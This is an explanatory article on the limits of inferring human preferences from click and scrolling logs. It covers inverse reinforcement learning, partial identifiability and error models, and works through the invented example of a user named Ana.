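# Which human preferences cannot be learned from clicks and scrolling

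## What a log of clicks and scrolling records, and what is inferred from it

Most websites and apps keep a log, which is a record of what they show a person and what the person does there, including clicks, scrolling, typing and time spent on each page. Companies that run recommender systems (the software that picks and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees) use logs to guess what each user would like next. Some artificial intelligence researchers propose that machines could also learn what people want in general by observing what people do, and logs are a plentiful record of behavior that is easy to collect.

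A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and a person can hold one without ever acting on it. A log of clicks and scrolling records only actions, so preferences have to be inferred from it. This inference fails for some preferences because they affect clicks and scrolling too little or in misleading ways.

### What a log contains

Each log entry pairs a situation, the page as the device displayed it, with an action, what the person did next. The log stores the page either as code or as an image of the screen. According to Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, recommenders work mainly from mouse-overs, pauses in scrolling, clicks, likes and reposts. Engagement is the total amount of this recorded interaction. Exposure is whatever the system put on the screen, whether or not the person noticed it.

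Even a complete log leaves out a good deal. If a post stays on the screen for nine seconds, the entry is the same whether the person read it or looked out of the window. *Log2Motion* (2026) points out that logs record what users did, but not how they physically did it or what constrained them. A tap on the nearest button therefore looks the same whether the person had a free hand or was holding a baby. Logs also leave out the person's beliefs and reasons, and everything that happens once the device is off.

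A log also contains things the person never chose. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that writes statements about a person from emails or screenshots. One participant found that the system had, with fairly high confidence, mistaken the content of a phishing email for one of their interests.

### Revealed, stated and considered preference

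People use "what she wants" for at least three different things, and a log bears on them very unequally.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. If a shopper takes a rye loaf when a white one is next to it, the observer concludes that she prefers rye. Lazar and colleagues add that people choose only among the options they notice, a restriction that matters a great deal on a screen. If the shopper never saw the sourdough on the bottom shelf, her choice is no evidence that she prefers rye to sourdough.

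A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked, as when a guest tells the host that she would rather have tea than coffee. People can state preferences about choices they have never had to make, but the way they are asked affects their answers. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes how people may favour different options depending on when they are asked and whether the question presents the options as losses or gains.

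A considered preference is what a person would choose with adequate information, a full set of options and enough self-control. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *The Inversion Problem*. Someone loves Doritos and will finish any bag within reach, so she buys only small bags. She then gets a "smart" pantry that learns from what she eats, and it orders large bags, then more of them. The pantry records her eating accurately and predicts it well, but she would still choose the small bags.

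Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so any claim about one is open to dispute. Lyngs and colleagues present the dispute as a fictional meeting at a technology company, where a libertarian executive called Randy objects that it is disrespectful to override someone's present desires in favour of an "ideal" desire that the company has inferred. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) describe the economists' version in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. Leaving people alone respects their revealed preferences but does little about their mistakes, while nudging them corrects mistakes only by assuming that the same behaviour is good for everyone. Randy's objection is strong when a machine acts on its guess about what someone would ideally want. It is much weaker in the pantry example, because the owner herself would complain about the large bags.

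Kleinberg and colleagues also report a real case of this gap, an audit of Facebook in which Agan and co-workers found that the feed ranked posts by friends from another ethnic group lower, even after they controlled for the user's interest in the content. In a survey, the same users seemed to value posts from their own group and the other group equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to quick, automatic clicking. They note that the pattern was missing from Facebook's friend suggestions, where people decide more deliberately, and that time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version.

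### From actions to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the main formal method for inferring preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, and the machine learns behaviour that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This definition rests on the strong assumption that the observed behaviour earns the highest possible score.

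Suppose a page has one link to news and one to sport, and a reader prefers either news or sport. Assume that people click the link they prefer eight times in ten and the other link twice in ten. The reader clicks news three times in a row. If she prefers news, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If she prefers sport, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The ratio is 64 to 1, so an observer who began with even odds is now nearly certain that she prefers news. Real applications use the same reasoning to compare far more candidate reward functions, over chains of actions in which each step changes the next situation.

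The "eight times in ten" is a choice model, an assumed rule that turns preferences, beliefs and circumstances into actions, and it came from outside the log. If people instead click whatever link is on top, and news was on top each time, the same three clicks are equally likely under both hypotheses and the odds stay even.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that common choice models, which treat people as optimal or as optimal with some randomness, are far simpler than the true relation between a person's preferences and behaviour, which may lead to systematic error. Even a correct choice model may not identify a person's preferences because, as Ng and Russell observed, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

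More clicks improve the prediction of clicks, but inferring what a person wants also requires some account of how wanting leads to clicking. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the return times of sound pulses into distances because they know from physics how fast sound travels in water at a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, they couldn't work out the distances, even with a million more pulses.

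### Why logs looked better than video or books

The question of which preferences clicks leave out comes from a post by two machine-learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, about what goes wrong when inverse reinforcement learning uses a mistaken model of the person. They observed that the method is appealing partly because it could learn from almost any record of behaviour, including YouTube videos, history books, novels, and Facebook's logs, which contain trillions of data points.

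Videos and books are hard to learn preferences from because they do not separate the situation from the action. One example is a film of two co-pilots. The frames show little of the aircraft's state and often jump forward in time, and the action that matters may be a nudge of the controls or a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is contentious whether the blow is evidence about his values. Using software to label actions in the video would build in an answer without anyone noticing.

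Logs avoid the labelling problem because a computer can store the page as the state and each click or scroll as the action, whether people are using Facebook or doing any other task on a computer. Steinhardt and Evans named two limits. Many people can hardly use a computer, so nobody can learn their values this way, and some preferences, such as those over physical activities, seem hard to learn from behaviour on a screen. Their passage is only a few sentences long, and they ran no experiment on either limit. They may also have slightly overstated what logs can show. A log records exactly which action someone took but not whether it expressed a preference, and a click to get a box out of the way can be a reflex like the pilot's.

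Language models have since made screens much easier to interpret. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a model receives images of a user's past interactions and summarizes the user's preferences in one first-person sentence, under instructions not to go beyond the visible evidence. *PersonalAlign* (2026), by Lyu, Chen and colleagues, prompts a model to give a confidence level with each preference and to write "None" where the evidence is weak.

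These inferences can be accurate. In the study by Shaikh and colleagues, 18 participants judged about 76% of the statements that the system drew from their emails to be correct, and five people who let it monitor their screens for five days judged 79% correct. Those percentages cover plain facts, such as someone's employer, as well as preferences, so they do not measure how well the system infers preferences alone. All five participants in the screen study also said that the system missed events away from the computer.

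In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored their inferences higher for depth than those from the method of Shaikh and colleagues (1.17 against −0.37), but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers concede that their system over-interprets (one participant called its output "dramatized") and that an outside observer will always lack some of the context. Better software has greatly improved the interpretation of what is on the screen, but it has not helped with people who seldom use one or with the parts of life that never appear there.

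### What depends on the inference

A company usually builds a recommender system by collecting the posts that a user has interacted with, training a predictor of future interaction, and ranking new posts by the prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the company wants only engagement, it has no hidden quantity to get wrong. If it wants users to be satisfied, it has to infer their satisfaction from their behaviour, and the inference can be wrong. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of algorithms in general, arguing that they learn preferences by observing behaviour and fail where psychological biases affect choices. According to Lazar and colleagues, large platforms typically supplement predicted engagement with survey-based measures of quality and automatic policy checks, though behavioural data remain dominant.

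The second use is more ambitious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machines begin uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the "ultimate source" of information about them. Behaviour here includes more than clicking, since a person may also deliberately teach the machine, which hardly happens when a website logs activity in the background. Russell also uses feeds that maximise clicks as his example of a badly chosen objective.

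A recommender needs to learn preferences about items on a screen, and these are what a log records in most detail. A machine that runs someone's household or advises a city would need to learn preferences about nearly everything, and Steinhardt and Evans had in mind machines far more powerful than any human, acting with much broader scope. A missing preference that leads a recommender to suggest a dull evening's viewing could lead such a machine to take away something people care about a great deal.

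### Ana's four weeks

Ana is an invented person. The entries below are her log for four weeks. She also sings in a choir, but nothing about it appears in the log. Cookie banners are website notices requesting permission to store tracking files.

| Entry in the log | Reading by engagement | Another reading that fits as well |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours of short videos | Videos are what she values most | She keeps meaning to stop after ten minutes |
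| 12 hours of nursing-course notes | She enjoys the notes, but less than the videos | The notes bore her and she wants to be a nurse |
| Two visits to a petition for a river clean-up | She hardly cares about the river | She cares a lot, and a petition takes only a few minutes |
| "Accept all" on 40 cookie banners | She is happy for websites to track her | She wanted the banner gone |
| Nothing about singing | She has no interest in singing | She sings in a choir |

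The videos and the notes come to 42 hours, about 6% of the 672 hours in four weeks. Nothing in the log supports the right-hand column over the middle one. The engagement reading depends on a choice model, assumed in advance, in which time and clicks are proportional to wanting. That may be good enough for ranking Ana's videos, but an assistant that planned her evenings on the same basis would schedule videos during choir practice.

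Someone who holds a log like Ana's and has to decide what it can yield would do well to work in this order:

1. State the choice model. Write down the rule that is supposed to connect wanting with clicking, including what the person noticed and knew. For the cookie banners, that means saying whether refusing took one click or five.
2. Check for each kind of preference that the log may miss: those about life away from the screen, those about shared conditions such as a clean river that no single click selects, those that the layout or missing information hid, and those that the person's own habits run against.
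3. Add what is lacking, either as data (a question put to Ana, a record from outside the screen) or as an assumption that others can see and dispute.
4. Test the inferred preference against something other than more clicks. A model that predicts Ana's forty-first "accept all" has shown that it can predict Ana's clicking, which was never in doubt.

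## What clicks can establish about preferences, even in principle

Suppose that an app shows Ana a video and an article side by side 100 times, and she opens the video 80 times. Economists and machine-learning researchers often model this kind of choice with a logistic formula:

P(video) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δu + b)))

P(video) is the probability that she opens the video. Δu is how much she prefers the video to the article, and is negative if she prefers the article. b is the pull of the presentation, which includes anything about the page that draws her to the video regardless of what she wants, such as a larger picture. β is how consistently she chooses. When β is near zero, she clicks almost at random, and when it is large, she nearly always opens whichever option her preference and the presentation together favour.

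### What 80 clicks in 100 fix

Ana's odds of opening the video are 80 to 20, or 4. Under the formula, those odds equal exp(β(Δu + b)), so β(Δu + b) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. This single equation has three unknowns, β, Δu and b, so very different values satisfy it.

| Explanation | β | b | Δu | Video clicks now | Video clicks with equal presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She clearly prefers the video | 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
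| She slightly prefers the video and clicks very consistently | 10 | 0 | 0.14 | 80% | 80% |
| She prefers the article, but the layout pulls her to the video | 1 | 2 | −0.61 | 80% | 35% |

More clicks would pin down her true rate more precisely, but they could not distinguish between the rows, because every row gives each click the same probability. After 100 clicks, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%, while a million clicks would fix it to within a tenth of a percentage point. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Here only the product β(Δu + b) is identifiable. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the general problem "partial identifiability".

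Confusing β with Δu is often harmless. Multiplying all of Ana's preferences by ten and dividing β by ten is like switching from metres to centimetres, and her ranking stays the same. But the confusion matters when comparing people. If Ana opens the video 80% of the time, her flatmate opens the article 80% of the time, and they share one screen, we can't tell from their clicks who would mind more about not getting their choice. It also matters if β changes during the day, because someone who clicks more erratically when tired would seem to have weaker preferences at night.

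Confusing b with Δu is worse, because it can reverse the ranking, as in the last row of the table.

If b is zero and β stays constant, an observer can learn from clicks both the order of Ana's preferences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose Ana also picks the video over a quiz 94 times in 100. Since ln(94/6) ≈ 2.75, about twice 1.39, the video beats the quiz by about twice as much as it beats the article. The observer can measure this only because she is inconsistent. If she opened the video every time, the observer would learn the order of the options but not the size of the gaps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that noisy comparisons can carry more information about a reward function than perfect ones, because the rate of mistakes reveals how close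 two options are. They caution that the result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise.

### Chains of actions

In most browsing, each click changes what the person can do next. This adds a separate ambiguity about what the person prefers, even if the page's design doesn't influence their clicks and the observer knows exactly how they make decisions.

For example, Ana spends 12 hours reading nursing notes on a course website, where she can take a test afterward. She may find the notes boring or enjoy them, and the table shows scores for both possibilities.

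| What Ana does | Score if the notes bore her | Score if she enjoys them |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the notes | −2 | +2 |
| Then takes the test | +5 | +1 |
| Or closes the notes without taking the test | 0 | −4 |
| Watches a video instead | +1 | +1 |
| **Total for notes and test** | **3** | **3** |
| **Total for notes without test** | **−2** | **−2** |

The totals match, so a person who compares totals behaves identically in both cases. She reads the notes and takes the test.

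Potential-based shaping turns the first column into the second. It assigns every page s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from page s to page s′. The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later. In the table, γ is 1, the notes page has a potential of 4, and everything else has a potential of 0. Ana therefore gains 4 points when she arrives at the notes and loses 4 when she leaves them, whichever way she leaves. Over a whole visit, the additions cancel except for her starting page's potential, which her choices cannot affect.

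Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of change never alters the optimal behaviour. They also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, one can't be sure that any other change will preserve it, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. If a person chooses noisily in the standard way, her behaviour determines her reward function except for shaping and for moving reward between the possible results of one action without changing the average. If she always acts optimally, even more reward functions fit. If she never reaches some part of the website, her behaviour provides no information about the rewards there.

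*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the models it describes, choice probabilities determine only the differences between the long-run values of the actions available at each point. On a website with ten pages and three links on each, the three click probabilities for a page must add up to one, so a perfect log supplies two independent numbers per page, or 20 in all. The reward function has 30 entries, one for each link on each page, so the observer needs ten more facts from elsewhere, such as the value of one link on every page.

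Rawat and Rust also describe a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly but is useless. It scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the video and the article, the scores are ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61, which differ by 1.39, so the fit is exact. But these scores only restate the click rates, so a good fit to the click log is no evidence that an inferred reward function describes what anyone wants.

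These ambiguities start to matter when circumstances change. Suppose the college cancels the test, so that opening the notes now simply ends the visit. If the notes bore Ana, opening them is worth −2 and the video +1, so she watches the video. If she enjoys them, opening them is worth +2 and she reads on. Two reward functions that no log from the old website could tell apart now predict opposite behaviour. (They would still agree if someone recalculated the shaping for the new links, but a reward function learned from the old website has the old links built into its scores.)

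Watching Ana after the cancellation would distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments determines their reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in those environments. The proof still assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

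*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behavior can reveal about a person's preferences when we don't know how those preferences lead to behavior. It models a person as a pair, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The person's good sense, biases and mistakes are all part of the planner. A pair is compatible with a policy if p returns exactly that policy when given R.

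Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, which is far more than any log contains. They prove that every reward function is still compatible with every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit perfectly and make no sense. Applied to Ana, they would be:

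- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Ana wants nothing, and all her clicks are reflexes.
- **A greedy planner with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.** The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Ana wants every click exactly as she makes it, including all 40 clicks on "accept all".
- **An anti-greedy planner with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.** This planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Ana hates every click and never fails to make it.

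Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour in terms of what they want and how well they pursue it has an opposite that fits equally well. Suppose Ana studies nursing every week. She may want to be a nurse and be good at pursuing that goal, but her behaviour would also fit if she dreaded the job and was so bad at avoiding it that she consistently did things that led to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that he does. The two aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call, so her actions can't show which one she has. Seeing how she thinks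 could settle it, if one could be sure what each part of her thinking stood for. In practice people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets those hands is already making large assumptions about what sort of person she is.

Two theories of a person's preferences can make identical predictions without being equally good, because people want to act on preferences. A friend who thinks Alice wants money and a friend who thinks she wants Bob predict the same call but would give her opposite advice. In physics, by contrast, a rival to general relativity that always made the same predictions would be just as useful, according to *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result.

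The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and co-workers about machines that know nothing about the true reward function. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function under which it will fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any machine.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually reject the absurd ones by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

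Suppose the shortest program for everything Ana would ever do is a million lines long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because adding a few lines to run the planner on the reward function would turn the pair into a program for her behaviour. The degenerate pairs are only a few lines longer than a million. The greedy one, for instance, is the program for her behaviour plus an instruction to give 1 point for whatever that program does. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

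A sensible pair is probably longer, since it has to specify which of Ana's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much someone will pay for something. In one experiment the number was the last digits of the person's social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of the effect for each product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky gave participants a well-known gambling puzzle, the participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

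The claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments like these. Their result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair was very short. But reversing the signs of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a program's length in any ordinary language. So even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana wants to be a nurse or dreads it. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either.

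### Christiano's argument about mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, treated the same difficulty as an engineering problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). His "easy" problem assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considered it wide open.

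Christiano argues that if a machine only has to do what Ana does, it can copy her, and a more accurate model of her is always better. But a perfectly accurate model would also reproduce her mistakes. To serve her better than she serves herself, the machine must distinguish the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should drop. For her 30 hours of videos, it has to estimate how many of those hours were lapses. It can only do this with a model of human error, which is why he writes that "the error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

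An error model can't be improved in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate, because dividing the same 30 hours differently into wishes and lapses leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano expects that describing how people depart from rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect much help from asking what the brain is built to maximise, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, rather than the preferences we want to learn.

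He concedes that in narrow domains people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right, so the method can work for driving from one place to another. He doubts it can work for designing a city or running a company. He offers arguments rather than experiments, but the formula for Ana's clicks supports him on a small scale. The 80% is a prediction, and inferring her preference from it requires a value for b, which is a tiny error model.

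### Modest assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that preferences can be known. People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, by which they mean beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

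This reply works well against the absurd explanations, and few would dispute its assumptions. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, Ana doesn't hate everything she does. If people mostly care about outcomes rather than individual clicks, she doesn't have a separate desire to click each "accept all".

General principles about human nature are much less useful for choosing between the explanations that someone with a click log actually has to consider. A preference of 1.39 for the video and a preference of 0.61 for the article are both plausible for ordinary people. Choosing between them requires a figure for how strongly the layout influences clicks, which those principles don't provide.

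A small error in an observer's assumptions can reverse the preference she infers. Suppose β is 10 and she assumes that the layout has no pull, so she infers that Ana prefers the video by 0.14. If b is really 0.2, Ana prefers the article by 0.06. If β is 1, the same error leaves the order right, because Ana prefers the video by 1.19 and the observer infers 1.39. Researchers have started to study this problem in general. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far behaviour can depart from each standard choice model before the inferred reward function is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slight error in the model can cause a large one in the result.

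Besides preventing mistakes, an accurate error model can also let an observer learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole who could go for one of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better, so an observer who knows about her optimism can infer her preference from her choice.

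### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Another reply is to measure people's biases where their goals are obvious and apply the measurements elsewhere. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which economists could infer from the direction of serves what each player believed about the chances of winning, because a server plainly wants to win the game.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this for reward functions. They simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged risks. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the planning on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. They scored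 each method by planning as well as possible for the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the best achievable true reward the resulting plan earned.

Averaged over all the simulated people, the method earned 89.5%. The same network earned 67.0% when the researchers trained it to assume perfect planning and 79.7% when they trained it to assume the standard kind of noise, so learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact planning program. For simulated people who planned perfectly, the exact program earned 98.1% and the learned planner earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. However, the exact program earned only 8.7% when the simulated people chose with the standard noise.

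Their most useful result for anyone with a log is that a method can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong rewards. One version of the network learned the planner and the rewards together, with no known goals and no initial assumption that people plan well. For the perfect planners, it predicted moves on new grids better than any other method, getting 72.4% right, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6%. The exact program predicted only 25.7% of the moves, partly because several moves were often equally good, but its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this, since many wrong pairs of planner and reward predict behaviour perfectly well.

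The approach is promising but unproven for people. Shah and colleagues used no human data, and they call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. This is a serious problem for learning from click logs. A company could ask Ana to find a train time and measure how the layout misleads her, but she may be misled differently when she scrolls through videos, and nobody knows her goal then.

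### Uses that need only part of the reward function

The most successful reply is that many uses do not require the whole reward function. According to Skalse and colleagues, the exact condition is that all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer, so it doesn't matter which of them is true.

Which of the three explanations of Ana's 80 clicks is correct matters for some uses and not for others. An app that keeps its layout and wants to predict her next click can use any of them. A designer who plans to give the video and the article equal prominence needs to know more, because she would then click the video either 80% or 35% of the time, depending on the explanation. An assistant that chooses for her needs the sign of Δu, which the clicks don't determine. An assistant that weighs her wishes against her flatmate's also needs its size.

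Some of the harmless cases are valuable. Barnes and co-workers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, which Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. This is the kind of narrow domain that Christiano had in mind, since most people who ask for directions want to reach their destination. Rawat and Rust also cite proofs that some predictions about changed circumstances hold for every reward function that fits the data, though others depend on which assumptions the researcher adds.

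The reply fails when the inferred preferences have to guide action in a setting unlike the one that produced the log. Skalse and colleagues proved that if actions have different results in the new setting, the data may place essentially no limits on the inferred rewards for those actions. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as the action itself, which is how people normally think of wanting something. For example, opening the notes is worth more to Ana if it leads to a qualification. An assistant that arranged her week would change the results of many of her actions, so a log of her old weeks would be a poor guide to what she wanted from the new ones.

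## Preferences about life away from the screen, and people who are seldom on one

The difficulties so far arise even when a preference influences what someone clicks, but many preferences hardly do. Ana goes to choir every Thursday, and her log has no record of it because she knows the way to the church hall, the conductor hands out the music on paper and nobody pays online. People also care about how a swim feels, what a stew tastes like, whether they live near the sea and whether they can sit with a sick parent. A log can contain at most a proxy for preferences like these, meaning a recorded action that stands in for what the person cares about.

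### What makes a proxy good

A proxy is good if people who have the preference leave the trace much more often than people who don't. The table uses invented percentages for a month's log. The last two columns give the factors by which an observer should multiply the odds that someone has the preference.

| Preference and possible entry | People with the preference who leave it | People without it who leave it | If the entry appears | If it does not |
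|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing in Ana's choir: no possible entry | 0% | 0% | – | × 1 |
| Exercise: opens a fitness app | 30% | 20% | × 1.5 | × 0.88 |
| Swimming: pays for a lane at the pool | 40% | 2% | × 20 | × 0.61 |

An observer who starts with even odds that Ana loves swimming should raise them to 20 to 1 after seeing a swimming booking. The booking is strong evidence because it names the activity, costs her money and has few other explanations. A fitness app is weaker evidence because it may have come with the phone, or she may have downloaded it in January and forgotten it.

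The lack of a booking is much weaker evidence. It lowers the chance that she loves swimming from 50% to about 38%, since most keen swimmers in this example turn up and pay at the door. The strength of this evidence depends on how the local pool takes bookings. If the pool took them only online, perhaps 95% of keen swimmers would leave a record, and a missing booking would multiply the odds by about 0.05.

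Even a good proxy leaves out part of the preference. Ana's first order at a restaurant shows what she expected to enjoy, and a repeat order is better evidence because she has tasted the dish. But she may be ordering for her mother, and someone who can't afford restaurants never orders. Preferences about touch and care in person are even harder to infer. If Ana visits her grandmother, the log may contain a train ticket, but it won't show that she held her grandmother's hand. An observer who relied on the ticket might conclude that Ana would be just as happy with a video call, which is cheaper and quicker.

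### How much phone records reveal about exercise

Data on exercise suggest that phone records are a weak proxy for what people do away from the screen. In *Human Values and Digital Patterns in Physical Exercise*, Mejova and Kalimeri (2020) combined surveys of about 15,000 US residents with logs of technology use and tried to predict who exercises. Their best model scored 0.673, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the probability that the model ranks a random person who exercises above a random person who doesn't.

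The 15,000 people answered the questionnaires, but only 2,625 of them let the researchers record their phone use for a month. The 0.673 comes from about 2,620 of that smaller group. Mejova and Kalimeri added information to the model step by step.

| Information available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.513 |
| Also wealth, income, education and similar facts | 0.616 |
| Also moral values, from a questionnaire | 0.623 |
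| Also health | 0.650 |
| Also the kinds of website visited | 0.654 |
| The kinds of app used, in place of the websites | 0.671 |
| Both websites and apps | 0.672 |
| Also the time spent in health and fitness apps | 0.673 |

Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from asking people questions, and adding the phone records only raised the score from 0.650 to 0.673. Because the researchers added the records last, we can't tell from these figures how well the records would have done alone. Someone who has only such records would probably not reach 0.673.

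Time spent in fitness apps, the usual measure of engagement, made no statistical difference once the model accounted for which kinds of app a person had opened. What the app was for seemed to matter more. Apps for tracking a particular activity, such as running or cycling, had the largest shares of users who exercised regularly, while a general medical site and a pregnancy app were near the bottom. Some of these apps had only 11 users in the sample, so the exact order means little.

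Exercise is also an action, so predicting who exercises doesn't show who wants to. The researchers relied on people's own reports of whether they exercised. Wealth was among the strongest predictors, and Mejova and Kalimeri call for more research into what stops less wealthy people from living healthily. Anyone who assumed that people exercise as much as they want to would conclude that poorer people care less about it, when they may have less time or nowhere safe to run.

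### Plans that pay off somewhere else

Ana's 12 hours of nursing notes are in the log because she reads them on a screen. If she passes the exam and gets a job on a ward, the log will probably contain little about either. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which a student reads course notes and Wikipedia most days, then takes a final exam and gets an internship because of the result. Emails might reveal some of the later steps, but the reading would still be heavily overrepresented. A log of a long-term plan can therefore contain mostly the tedious work and leave out the reason for doing it.

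A model of Ana might predict her behaviour well without including her goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100 days correctly, but if it fails to allow for two days when she has a cold, it gets only 98% right and is less accurate than the false model.

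The false model fails when circumstances change, as in the example of the cancelled test. If the college offered to count Ana's work in a care home instead of the exam, the model would wrongly predict that she would keep reading.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of someone's behaviour would reveal their goal. For example, a person studying for an exam might skip chapters that aren't on the syllabus, while someone reading for pleasure would not. They think the objection is reasonable, but point to a case where a similar expectation was wrong. Linguists describe sentences as tree-structured, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. This shows that a model with the right mechanism can predict less well than one without it, but not how often that would happen with people's plans.

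They tentatively suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right. For Ana, these would include the days after the exam. Suppose the log continues for 30 days after day 100 and she never opens the notes again. The model in which she enjoys them is then right on only 99 of 130 days, or 76%. To fit the later days, we would have to add the suspicious coincidence that she lost interest on the day she took the exam.

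### Records that are too short or leave something out

Ana's log covers four weeks, but a nursing course takes years. When a record is shorter than the plan, the person's goal can remain unknown however steadily she pursues it. Reading the notes and passing a practice test would be sensible first steps for someone who wants to be a nurse, but also for someone who needs a certificate to keep her job in a care home, or who is helping her brother with the same course. We can tell these people apart only if the record continues until they would act differently.

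Companies tend to have many more short records of different people than long records of one person, but joining the short records together doesn't reliably show how one person's behavior changes over time. Suppose a college looks at 300 visitors to its website one evening and finds 100 reading notes, 100 taking practice tests and 100 looking at nursing jobs. They may all be following the same plan and have reached different stages. Or they may be three kinds of visitor, some who like reading, some who like quizzes and some who want a job. The snapshot fits both explanations, and including more visitors wouldn't show which is right.

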